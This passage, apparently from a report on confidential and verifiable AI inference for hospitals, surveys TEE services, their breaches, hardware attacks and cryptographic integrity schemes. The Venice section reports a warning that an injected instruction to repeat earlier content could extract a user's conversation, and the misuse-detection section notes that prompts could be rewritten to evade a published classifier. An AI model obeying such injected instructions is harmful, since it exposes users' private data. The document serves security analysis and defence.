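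In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added the protection to its Model Vault service at no extra charge, which is consistent with the protection being inexpensive to run. By comparison, Bel-0's encryption and FlashProve's proofs each multiply the computing work by about 70 or more.

### What outsiders can check in existing services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers use Apple's own chips. Apple says it lists the fingerprint of every software release in a public log that it can extend but not rewrite, and that an iPhone will not send a request to a server whose software is missing from the log. Researchers can download the releases and run them on a Mac, but Apple has published the source code of only some components. Another company relays the requests, which hides users' internet addresses from Apple's servers.

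Outsiders can therefore examine Apple's software closely, but they have to take more of the hardware on trust. To forge an attestation, a provider that uses Intel or AMD processors would need to break the hardware or get the chip maker's help, whereas Apple is both the provider and the chip maker. Apple says an outside observer monitors how it prepares the servers, which helps, but users can't repeat that check.

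Researchers have found flaws in Apple's system. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid the researcher Drinor $150,000 for a path traversal flaw, which lets a file name point outside its intended folder. Payments this large give skilled people a reason to look for flaws.

Cohere's Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated set of machines. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes virtual machines protected by TDX or SEV-SNP and paired with NVIDIA graphics processors in confidential mode. An Intel service compares each machine with the approved configuration when it starts, so customers don't rely on Cohere alone for that check. Cohere's Manoj Govindassamy told Kerner that every response comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or once at start-up. Cohere plans to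 publish the software that serves the models. Until it does, customers can confirm that the approved software is running but can't read it to see whether it logs their queries.

*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman announced tests of this newer service with a small group of business customers on 25 November. OpenAI says that prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware, whose security others can verify independently. It lists the service as an alpha release and has given no date for general availability, so most outsiders can examine only OpenAI's documents.

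A 2025 paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs proposes protecting customers' data by decrypting their queries only inside trusted virtual machines. The design is also meant to protect Anthropic's model weights. Outsiders can use the paper to criticise the design, but not to check a running service.

Some smaller companies disclose more. jer and extro list the weaknesses of sol pbc's service:

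- The model server keeps a cache of recent prompts until newer ones displace them or the machine restarts.
- The sizes and timing of streamed answers are visible on the network.
- The connection doesn't yet use encryption designed to resist quantum computers.
- No outsider has rebuilt the software to confirm its fingerprint or audited the design.

In the registry's table from May 2026, only one of 22 listed models passed every automatic check required for its type of service. Several failed because the endpoint was unreachable or no longer existed, so the count is a better measure of reliability than of cheating. For two models, the evidence did not cover the graphics processors. The registry also warned that a verification program it relied on, from Phala, read NVIDIA's and Intel's statements without checking their signatures, so a forged statement could have passed.

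### Physical access to the memory

The memory chips sit outside the processor, so someone with physical access to the server can attach a device to the wires that connect the chips to the processor. The data on those wires is encrypted, but in October 2025 researchers published three attacks that got around this protection.

Attacks have exploited the way current server processors encrypt memory, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext reappear knows that the value has returned, and can sometimes work out secret keys from enough repetitions. Intel's original SGX avoided this by changing the encryption with every write and checking that the data was current. These protections require extra stored data and memory traffic, and Intel dropped them when it extended SGX to the large memories that servers use.

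| Attack | Systems affected | Memory type | Approximate cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. This is much worse than reading one machine's memory, because anyone with such a key can sign a report for a computer with no protection, and the hospital's software will accept it. TEE.fail also used forged reports to make unprotected AI workloads appear to run on NVIDIA's confidential hardware.

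Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to prevent attacks by people with physical access to the memory, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA said that physical security, together with protections such as TDX, reduced the risk to its graphics processors.

These replies are consistent with the makers' documentation, but providers sell TEEs as protection from the provider, and a provider that owns its servers can open them whenever it likes. The replies are more reassuring if the provider rents servers from a large cloud company, because the provider's staff can't enter the cloud company's building. The hospital then relies on the cloud company's guards as well as the chip maker's design.

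Some providers changed hardware in response. After WireTap, Phala announced that it would move from SGX to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, noting that attestation can't be trusted once somebody extracts the keys. TEE.fail then showed that TDX had the same weakness.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a September attack that also requires control of the server and a device on the memory wires. The attack replays old encrypted data, which the processor accepts as current.

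### Where the machine is and who runs it

A standard attestation identifies the hardware and software but not their location. The hospital can't tell whether a genuine AMD processor is in a guarded data centre or in somebody's garage. jer and extro admit that their evidence shows neither where a machine is nor that it belongs to them.

Cloud companies could vouch for their own machines, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google Cloud's attestations for TDX and SEV-SNP contained no real endorsement from Google as the operator. The article describes a separate project, Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses, whom users would have to trust, confirm that a machine belongs to a cloud provider. Phala promotes the project as its response to the DDR5 attack and says it will let users detect and reject machines that somebody has moved.

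The missing location also matters when an attacker controls the network. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can silently divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine, even though the user's software has checked an attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, was among the affected systems.

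The attacker still needs a compromised machine, so diversion is most dangerous when combined with a physical attack or a software flaw. One badly guarded server could then put at risk queries meant for well-guarded ones. Chip makers can revoke the certificates of processors they know to be compromised, but this protects only users whose software checks the revocation list, which sol pbc's software does not yet do.

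### Phala's bypass mode

Phala runs models only on protected hardware, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), and promises that no intermediary on the host machine sees readable text. An attacker still stole queries from one of its servers, in one of the breaches that the Dragos study uncovered with planted secrets. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

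Developers need such modes because an engineer who can't log in to a protected machine or read its memory has trouble finding out why a program crashed. The danger is that a mode meant for testing stays on when customers start using the machine.

Phala had earlier warnings. The developer Steve Phillips had reported that its production traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode. In May, the registry found that every model under Phala's own label on RedPill, a service that sells access to them, started from a developer version of the operating system. This version let the operator log in from outside, and the registry noted that switching to the production version would prevent this. The registry found the problem by reading the attestations, which were genuine. A client that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the machines.

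Phala also had a breach in a different part of its configuration. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw, which the company fixed on 1 June, that let an outsider modify some customers' protected virtual machines. The attacker added a script that ran before the customer's program and may have read its decrypted settings, including any passwords stored there. Phala advised the affected customers to replace the machines and those secrets.

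Phala lost most of its business because of the November incident. By Miller's account, it was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter had sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent nothing after 11 November. Miller notes that services based on TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in three of the removed providers is more than their share of traffic would predict. Three cases are too few to show that these services are riskier than ordinary ones, but protected hardware clearly didn't make Phala safer in practice.

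### A flaw inside NEAR AI's protected zone

NEAR AI (2026) reported that an attacker had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the free program that ran its models. The TEE was on and working as intended, but SGLang runs inside it and has to read queries to answer them, so the attacker could read them too. On 8 November, the attacker could have observed every request on one server, including those sent in confidential mode. The company states that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

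Miller explains that two mistakes combined. NEAR AI never set the password that administrators are supposed to use to protect SGLang's management functions. It relied on a proxy program to keep outsiders away from these functions, and a bug in the proxy let a request through.

The attacker then moved into systems outside the TEE. NEAR AI confirmed that the attacker stole account details for about 100 users, as well as chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. It found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations or uploaded files in its chat product. The company replaced its credentials and fixed SGLang on all its servers.

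It is less clear whose confidential requests the attacker saw. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. It also hasn't said whether they included users of Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs the model GLM 5.3 Flash on NEAR AI's protected machines. The configuration file that Miller cites for the missing password belongs to that model, but this doesn't show that the attacker reached a server that handled Leo's chats.

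An attack of this kind also threatens integrity. The measurement records the software present at startup, so it stays the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw in that software. In principle, the intruder could then change a diagnosis while the attestation remained valid. NEAR AI has not reported that anyone altered an answer.

Because the code was public, reviewers could see part of the weakness before the attack. teemoon, a company that makes a phone app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software release since July. Miller recounts that its reviewers noticed the missing password in August and saw in September that only the proxy protected against an attack. They missed the function that could run an attacker's code and the bug in the proxy. Earlier in the year, the registry had given NEAR AI its "Stage 1" rating, the higher of the two it used. That rating covered how openly the company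 managed its attested software and did not guarantee that the software was free of bugs.

Fixing a flaw can take longer in an attested system, because users' devices reject software they don't recognize. When sol pbc replaced a release that had two security flaws, it kept the old one running while users updated their programs. For a time, a user with the latest program could still reach a machine running the flawed release, and that machine's attestation would pass every check.

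### Venice's unprotected header

Venice resells access to models on NEAR AI's and Phala's protected machines and advertises end-to-end encryption. The user's device encrypts the query to a key inside the TEE, so Venice can forward it without reading it. The protected machine has to encrypt the answer to a key that belongs to the user, so it needs a way to identify that key.

In Venice's system, that key travels in a header, a label attached to the request outside the encryption. Miller reports that Venice's own server rewrites the header on every request, so a dishonest employee or an intruder on that server could substitute another key and read the answers. The query is at risk too. The researcher KTibow published the flaw in November 2026. In a post that Miller reproduces, KTibow warned that Venice or Phala could read the conversation by inserting an instruction to repeat all the previous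 content. That would expose the patient's record as well as the diagnosis. Miller does not report that anyone used the flaw.

An attack in which a reseller replaces the user's key would work even if the hardware and its attestation were flawless, because the protected machine uses whatever key it receives exactly as its published code specifies. A safer design puts the user's key inside the encrypted query, where a reseller can't change it unnoticed.

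Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding the flaw, and Miller did one of those reviews. Venice also supplied the only model that passed the registry's automatic checks in May. Those checks covered the evidence from the hardware but not the answer's path back to the user.

Miller blames the unsystematic way people examine these services. The only professional audit he found was zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, the software NEAR AI and Phala build on. None of the private-inference providers he knew of offered rewards for finding flaws in it.

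## Getting integrity and confidentiality together

Securing one property can weaken the other. Researchers have built protocols that combine the two without protected hardware, so far mostly for small models.

### How a corrupted answer can reveal the key

Encrypting a query doesn't stop a dishonest server from running a cheaper model on it. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) explain in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that the server can also threaten confidentiality by returning a ciphertext made to decrypt properly under some keys and not under others. The server can then learn something about the key from the user's reaction.

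In the toy scheme used earlier to encrypt two measurements, the hospital's secret key is s = 321 and numbers wrap around at 10,000. The hospital decrypts a pair (a, b) by computing b − a · s, dividing by 100 and rounding. Suppose valid scores run from 0 to 49, and the hospital's software resends the query whenever it gets a score outside that range.

1. The server ignores the query and returns (1, 4,950). The hospital computes 4,950 − 321 = 4,629, rounds this to a score of 46, and carries on. If the key had been above 5,000, the result would have wrapped around to an impossible score and the hospital would have resent the query. The server now knows that the key is at most 5,000.
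2. The server answers the next query with (1, 2,450). The hospital gets a score of 21 and carries on again, so the key is at most 2,500.
3. Each reaction halves the range, and the server has the key after at most 14 queries.

The server can then read everything the hospital has ever encrypted with that key. Real keys contain many secret numbers, so attacking one takes more reactions, but Viand and colleagues cite practical key-recovery attacks on all major schemes. The hospital would find it hard never to react, since even a complaint to customer support counts.

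Nearly all work on homomorphic encryption avoids this problem by assuming an honest-but-curious server. A summary of *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* by one of its researchers notes that even a well-intentioned provider can violate this assumption if its code has a bug or an intruder briefly controls the server.

### How checking an answer exposes the query

Checks on integrity can weaken confidentiality. An auditor who checks a sample of real answers by rerunning the model has to read the queries. A provider that keeps a log as evidence creates another copy of the queries, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

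Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) write in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that audits of private systems usually rely on a third party with access to the training data, the model and the predictions. They add that even a trustworthy auditor may get the wrong result, because a provider can hand over a different model from the one it used.

The auditor could rerun the model inside its own TEE, so that its staff never see the records, but the hospital would then depend on a second set of protected machines. Another approach hides who sent a query. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes such a system, funion, and suggests adding TOPLOC's records of the model's activations to funion's messages. Hiding the sender would help a hospital less than most users, because a patient's record can itself identify the patient.

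Confidentiality can also make checking easier. A provider that can't read any query can't recognise the test queries and run the advertised model only on those.

### Hiding test cases among real ones

Dong, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion*, use this advantage to check a provider that may be malicious. Their method works as follows:

1. The hospital takes R real queries and makes B copies of each.
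2. It adds T public samples whose correct answers it knows, such as X-rays from a research collection.
3. It shuffles all RB + T inputs and runs each one through a two-party protocol that hides the inputs and answers from the provider.
4. It checks that the model got enough of the public samples right, for example 95%, and that all the copies of each query received the same answer. If either check fails, it rejects the whole batch.

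To falsify the answer to one query, the provider has to change all B copies in the same way and leave everything else alone. It can't tell the inputs apart, so it has to guess which ones to change. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The provider can choose B inputs in C(RB + T, B) ways, and only R of these choices consist of all the copies of one query. Its chance of success is therefore

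R / C(RB + T, B).

With two queries, two copies of each and two public samples, there are six inputs and 15 possible pairs. Two of those pairs would work, so the provider succeeds 13% of the time. With eight queries, eight copies of each and 100 public samples, there are 164 inputs and about 10.9 trillion ways to choose eight of them. The provider's chance is then less than one in a trillion. Dong and colleagues prove that falsifying more queries at once never improves the provider's odds, as long as T is at least B.

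The formula assumes that one wrong answer to a public sample exposes the provider, but a 95% threshold allows a few. If the provider can also answer three public samples wrongly without being exposed, its chance in the larger example rises to about 3 in 100 billion, which is still negligible.

The copies add many runs of the protocol. Eight queries require 164 runs, or about 20 each. Larger batches need fewer copies of each query, and a batch of 512 needs only five, for a total of about 5.2 runs per query. At that batch size, ResNet50, an image network with about 26 million weights, took 8.7 minutes and 11 gigabytes of communication per query over a simulated long-distance connection, so the whole batch would take about three days.

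CrypTFlow2, the protocol from the chest X-ray study, took 10.2 minutes and 29 gigabytes per query in the same test without checking anything. Fusion can run on Cheetah, a much faster two-party protocol, so its lower figures don't mean that checking adds no time or communication.

A more serious weakness for a hospital that wants a particular model is that Fusion measures only accuracy and doesn't identify which model the provider ran. With 100 public samples and a 95% threshold, a cheaper model that is right 93% of the time passes in about 29% of batches, and an honest provider's model that is right 96% of the time fails in about 21%. More samples would separate the two better, but a cheaper model trained on the public samples could still pass.

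The hospital could avoid that last problem by using its own past cases with known diagnoses, which the provider would not see.

The underlying two-party protocol must also preserve confidentiality when the server cheats. Dong and colleagues recommend protocols based on secret sharing, because a malicious server that builds garbled circuits may be able to extract extra information.

### Receipts for later audits

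A hospital may want to question a diagnosis months after receiving it. Arc, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, makes this possible without the provider keeping the query:

1. During training, the owners of the data commit to it, and the servers that train the model commit to the result.
2. With each prediction, the hospital receives a receipt that adds commitments to the query and the answer. The model's owner and the servers sign it.
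3. To request an audit, the hospital enters its own copies of the query and answer into a multi-party computation. The model's owner enters the model, and the data owners enter their data.
4. The servers check every input against the receipt. If one doesn't match, they identify who supplied it and stop.
5. If everything matches, they run the audit and show the hospital only the result.

The audit might determine whether tiny changes to a scan would have changed the diagnosis, or whose training data influenced it most.

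The fourth step would be very slow if the servers had to compute an ordinary fingerprint of a secret-shared model. Arc instead treats the model's weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, so weights of 2 and 3 become 2x + 3x². The servers pick a random x, say 5, and use their shares to compute the polynomial's value, 85. The owner then proves that the polynomial it committed to also equals 85 at that point. If the owner had entered weights of 2 and 4, the servers would have computed 110. Arc adds a random number to both sides so that the value reveals nothing about the weights.

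A receipt is 720 bytes, whatever the size of the model. The checks add between a few seconds and a few minutes to each prediction, which is at least ten times as long as the private prediction itself takes. With ordinary fingerprints instead, a single prediction by an image network with 3.9 million weights took more than 30 hours over a slow connection. The largest model tested had 85 million weights.

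The experiments used three servers, and at least two must be honest. The model's owner also has to keep the old version and take part in the audit. Arc can't force the owner to do either, but an owner that breaks off the audit can be identified. The audit's result can itself reveal something about the training data, so the participants have to agree in advance which audits to allow.

### Checking a decision tree on two servers

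*Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) deals with decision trees, a much simpler kind of model. A decision tree reaches a diagnosis through a series of comparisons, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above a threshold. The model's owner places an encrypted copy on two servers run by different companies, for example Amazon and Microsoft.

1. The hospital downloads an encrypted table of which measurement each comparison uses. It needs to do this only once.
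2. It combines the table with the patient's measurements, and sends the encrypted result to both servers along with an encrypted random number, A.
3. Each server makes every comparison in the tree on encrypted values, without contacting the other. Since they follow all the branches, neither learns which one applies to the patient.
4. For each possible diagnosis, the servers return shares of three numbers: a cost that is zero only for the correct one, a code for the diagnosis, and that code multiplied by A.
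5. The hospital combines the shares, finds the diagnosis with zero cost, and checks the multiplication.

If A is 37 and the code is 2, the third number is 74. A server that changes the code to 3 also has to change 74 to 111, which it can't do without knowing A.

The check adds about 3 to 4% to the running time. Over a long-distance connection, the protocol took 2.4 seconds for a heart-disease tree with 15 nodes (comparisons and end points), 40 seconds for one with 511, and more than five and a half hours for one with 262,143. The largest tree also required a one-time download of 22 gigabytes. Earlier protocols are much faster if the two servers share a fast local link, but they assume both servers are honest-but-curious.

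The scheme protects against one malicious server, but if the two servers collude, they can read everything. Li and Zhang also assume that the model's owner follows the protocol, so the check would not catch an owner that encrypted a simpler tree from the start.

### Proving a computation on encrypted data

A more general solution is to attach a proof to a homomorphic computation. The hospital can check a proof about the ciphertexts before it decrypts anything, so it never reacts to a corrupted answer. Viand and colleagues show that a standard encryption scheme and a zero-knowledge proof are enough to build this.

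Computations on encrypted data are hard to prove correct because they require so much work. Each operation on a ciphertext involves polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and the rounding steps that keep noise under control don't fit easily into the finite fields that most proof systems use. Proving bootstrapping correct is a research problem by itself. The encryption company Zama describes one such proof in *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs*. *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2026) makes these proofs smaller, but they take much longer to produce and check.

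Other researchers have the server compute the proof under encryption. The proof then covers the ordinary calculation, which is much smaller than the encrypted one, and the hospital decrypts the proof together with the answer. *Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports proving a calculation with about a million additions and multiplications in 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core, compared with 2.27 and 9.26 hours for two earlier systems.

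In *Laminate*, Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a calculation with 17 billion operations, roughly what a model with 8 billion weights needs to process one token. With the proof added, the encrypted computation took 21 to 33 times as much work, and the proofs were 52 to 54 megabytes. A variant with larger proofs took 10 to 14 times as much work. In both cases, the hospital would do much less work than it would running the calculation itself.

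If that overhead carried over to Bel-0, the encrypted version of Llama 3.1 8B, each token would take 6 to 20 seconds instead of 0.6. But Laminate works with encryption for exact whole numbers, not with the approximate scheme CKKS. The field is also young enough that basic mistakes still happen. In May 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues corrected a flaw that would have let a server pass off a false result, and the correction made their proofs larger.

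Systems for simpler calculations are closer to practical use. In *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026) call existing general approaches largely impractical. Their own system proves only the multiplication of a matrix by an encrypted list of numbers, and their slides give proof sizes of 183 to 250 kilobytes. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) describes a method that can link an encrypted result to a committed model. It proves that the result came from private numbers to which the server had committed, such as the weights in a weighted sum. The method can't multiply one encrypted number by another, which rules out most neural networks.

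The server could also run the homomorphic computation inside a TEE and send an attestation instead of a proof. A leak from the hardware would then reveal only ciphertexts. Viand and colleagues discussed this option in 2023 and noted that attestation had mostly resisted practical attacks. WireTap and TEE.fail have since extracted the keys that sign attestations, which weakens the case for this option.

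*Systematic Review on Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (April 2026) still describes it as an open challenge to check that a server ran the intended algorithm.

### The methods compared

Solberg lists four sources of evidence that a particular model produced an answer: trusted hardware, re-execution, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs. Only trusted hardware normally also hides the query from the provider. The table adds methods that protect confidentiality and methods that provide both integrity and confidentiality. The overheads come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

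| Method | What it protects | Against which provider | What the user has to trust | Cost | Model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-data-retention contract | Confidentiality, by promise | An honest one | The provider and its subcontractors | Almost no computation | Any size |
| Canary tokens | Reveal some leaks | One whose staff or intruders use the secrets | Nobody | The price of the test prompts | Any size |
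| Tests on text (*API-TAIL*) | Integrity of a batch | One that doesn't recognise the test | The tester's copy of the model | Under 16 cents per audit | Up to 31 billion weights |
| Recomputation with a shared seed | Integrity of a batch | Malicious, if the auditor picks the queries afterwards | The auditor, who sees the queries and weights | Rerunning the sampled answers | 8 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Integrity of one answer | Malicious | Cryptography | 70 to 95 times the processor time | 400 billion weights |
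| Homomorphic encryption (Bel-0) | Confidentiality | Honest-but-curious | Cryptography | About 70 times slower | 8 billion weights |
| Two-party computation (CrypTFlow2) | Confidentiality | Honest-but-curious | Cryptography | 15 minutes per image instead of 0.3 seconds | 7 million weights |
| TEE | Both | Malicious, but without physical access | The chip makers and the software inside | Usually under 10% of throughput | Up to 70 billion weights |
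| Fusion | Confidentiality and accuracy | Malicious | Cryptography and the test samples | 5 to 20 protocol runs per query | 26 million weights |
| Arc | Both, with later audits | Malicious | Two of three servers | Seconds to minutes added per prediction | Up to 85 million weights |
| *Silent Guardians* | Both, for the servers' work | One malicious server | The other server and the model's owner | 2.4 seconds to 5.6 hours | 15 to 262,143 nodes |
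| Homomorphic encryption with a proof (Laminate) | Both | Malicious, for integrity | Cryptography | 10 to 33 times homomorphic encryption alone | A test calculation, not a model |

A hospital that wants both properties from a large model therefore has to rely on a TEE for now. It can limit the damage from a hardware flaw by having the provider produce a cryptographic proof inside the TEE. An attacker who broke the hardware could still read the patient's record but could not forge the diagnosis. Running inside the TEE would not reduce the computation needed for the proof.

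### Detecting misuse of private queries

Providers want to read queries to detect users who seek help with crimes such as writing malicious software. OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for misuse even in their zero-data-retention terms. A provider that can't read queries has to detect these users another way.

With a TEE, the provider can run a misuse classifier alongside the model inside the protected zone. The user's privacy then depends on what the classifier is allowed to send out. It could block the request and report nothing, add to a count of the account's violations, or pass the whole exchange to the provider's staff. In September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was developing features to keep data private even from its employees. He made an exception for automated systems that would monitor for serious misuse and could pass the most critical cases to human reviewers.

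Such an exception can expose innocent users. If a classifier wrongly flags one query in 1,000 and a hospital sends 900 a day, the provider's staff would read about 27 patients' records a month.

Homomorphic encryption leaves fewer options, because the classifier's output is encrypted too. The server could multiply the encrypted answer by that output, which is 0 for misuse and 1 otherwise, so that anyone misusing the model decrypts only zeros. But the provider would never learn about the attempt, so it could not close the account or improve the classifier.

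Privacy advocates object that a provider can extend a scanner to new targets. In 2021, when Apple planned to have iPhones check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them, critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would use only images listed by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. It dropped the plan in December 2022.

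A TEE allows a somewhat better reply, because any change to the classifier changes the measurement. The user would know that something had changed, but not what, unless the provider published the classifier. Publishing it would let people who want to misuse the model rewrite their prompts until the classifier passed them. An outside auditor could inspect the classifier in confidence, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

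The opposite objection is that a classifier inside the zone catches too little. If it examines one conversation at a time, an attacker can split a harmful project across many accounts, and investigators have no records they could use to connect the accounts. The provider can partly make up for this by vetting customers before offering them private service, which is easier with a hospital than with an anonymous user. The objection is weaker for open models, since a misuser can download the weights and run them without monitoring, and strongest for closed models that can do things no open model can.

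## A hospital querying a diagnostic model

### How hospitals use AI models

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic record systems, up from 66% a year earlier. These figures come from a national survey that ONC, the US government's health-technology office, analysed. Of the hospitals with such models, 80% used some from the company that supplies their record system, 52% used some from other companies, and 50% had built some themselves. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger group, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

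Generative AI arrived later. In the same year, 31.5% of hospitals used it in their record systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of 120 surveyed health systems used at least one AI application of any kind, up from 59% in 2025.

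None of these figures separates hosted models from models that run inside the hospital, and hospitals use both. Digital Health Insights names eight health systems, including Boston Children's Hospital and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, that have adopted ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI hosts. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared GE HealthCare software that finds feeding tubes on X-rays. The software runs on the mobile X-ray machine itself and needs no internet connection, as Murphy reports in *FDA clears GE HealthCare's imaging-AI feeding tube detection software* (2026).

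HIT Consultant (2026) warns that passing patient data through model providers and gateways gives attackers more places to attack. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which 86% of doctors called data privacy assurances critical to wider adoption.

### What the contract promises

A US hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model needs a contract that meets HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records. In one such contract, a version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* apparently from November 2024, the company promises to safeguard the records, report any improper use it learns of, and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions.

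The addendum gives the hospital much less assurance about the integrity of predictions. The hospital has to test the service's accuracy for its own purposes and let only qualified staff use the answers. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for a diagnosis and caps its total liability at the greater of one million dollars and three times the customer's fees for the past year. It also states that the service is not intended as a medical device. The addendum does not oblige OpenAI to answer with a particular model, so a hospital that wants that promise has to get it into its main service contract.

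Under OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), programs may send patient records only from accounts for which OpenAI has switched on zero data retention or a weaker setting. The weaker setting stops logging for human review but lets some features store data. The hospital must activate this separately for each organisation account. OpenAI may still screen the records automatically for misuse and keep the resulting scores and dates indefinitely, though not the text. If the scores suggest persistent violations, OpenAI can end the agreement, and the hospital must then stop sending records. A hospital that relies on one provider for diagnoses therefore needs a fallback even if nobody swaps the model.

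### What a swap could cost patients

As an illustration, suppose a hosted model looks for lung tumours on chest scans, and 5% of the patients have one. The advertised model has a sensitivity of 92%, meaning that it finds 92% of the tumours, but the provider replaces it with one that finds 86%. Among 1,000 scans with 50 tumours, the advertised model would miss four and the replacement would miss seven. Three more patients would therefore miss an early diagnosis, unless a radiologist caught what the model missed.

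The hospital could try to notice this by tracking outcomes. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

[(1.645 · √(0.92 · 0.08) + 0.842 · √(0.86 · 0.14)) / (0.92 − 0.86)]² ≈ 152,

where 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.842 sets the power. In 152 cases, the hospital would expect about 12 misses from the advertised model and 21 from the substitute, and would raise the alarm at around 18. At 5% prevalence, it takes about 3,000 scans to collect 152 cases. By then, the swap has caused about nine extra misses.

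A hospital that scans 100 patients a day would need a month to reach 3,000, and then longer to learn which patients had tumours. It also has to follow up the patients the model cleared, because if it investigates only flagged scans, it never finds the tumours the model missed, and every model appears to have a sensitivity of 100%.

This method can hardly detect partial substitution. If the provider diverts one scan in ten to a substitute model, overall sensitivity falls only to 91.4%. By the same formula, detecting this drop requires about 12,900 cases, or 259,000 scans, which would take this hospital seven years.

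Counting how often the model flags a scan is quicker, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis, but it is not sensitive enough either. If the original and substitute models both wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients, a complete swap lowers the share of flagged scans from 14.1% to 13.8%. The hospital would need about 83,000 scans to detect this change.

Outcome monitoring can still find problems that neither a cryptographic proof nor an attestation would reveal. The right model may perform badly because the hospital has bought a new scanner or its patients differ from those in the training data. Guerra-Manzanares, Lechuga Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for Healthcare*, found that most studies of privacy-preserving training tested their models on data resembling the training data. Such tests are a poor guide to performance when patients vary between hospitals.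 But outcome monitoring is too slow to be the main test for model substitution, it can't identify the cause of a decline, and it doesn't show who read the scans.

Many hospitals do less than this. ONC found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, while 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital did so.

### US law on patient records

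Under HIPAA, a company that handles patient records for a hospital is a business associate. It may use the records only as its contract and the law allow, and it must protect them and tell the hospital about breaches.

Encryption does not remove these duties. HHS, the US health department, says that a cloud company is a business associate even if it holds only encrypted records and has no key. It reasons that the company still maintains the records, and that encryption can't stop malware from corrupting them or a disaster from making them unavailable. A provider that runs a model on homomorphically encrypted scans or inside a TEE would therefore very likely need a HIPAA contract too.

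If a thief steals records encrypted to HHS's standard but doesn't get the key, the company doesn't have to report the theft to the hospital as a breach. A hospital shouldn't assume that a new method such as homomorphic encryption meets that standard.

The duties also apply to subcontractors. Under HHS guidance quoted by the law firm Mintz (2016), a cloud company that works for a business associate becomes a business associate too. A gateway that might send a patient's notes to any of five providers would therefore need suitable contracts with all five.

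HIPAA's Security Rule requires "integrity", which it defines as records not having been improperly altered or destroyed. A provider could meet this requirement and still read the scans with a cheaper model than the one it promised.

### US law on changes to a diagnostic model

The FDA is more concerned with which model is running. It regulates most software intended to diagnose disease as a medical device, so the manufacturer needs its authorisation. The manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change that lowered sensitivity from 92% to 86% would probably qualify.

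Since AI models change often, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their risks. The 2025 version keeps these elements. A plan for the lung model might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new scans, provided each new version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

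Releasing the 86% version would then break the plan. According to the 2024 guidance, this would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", so the manufacturer couldn't legally sell it across state lines, and the FDA may seize it or seek a court order. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that some changes need a new application even if the manufacturer has a plan.

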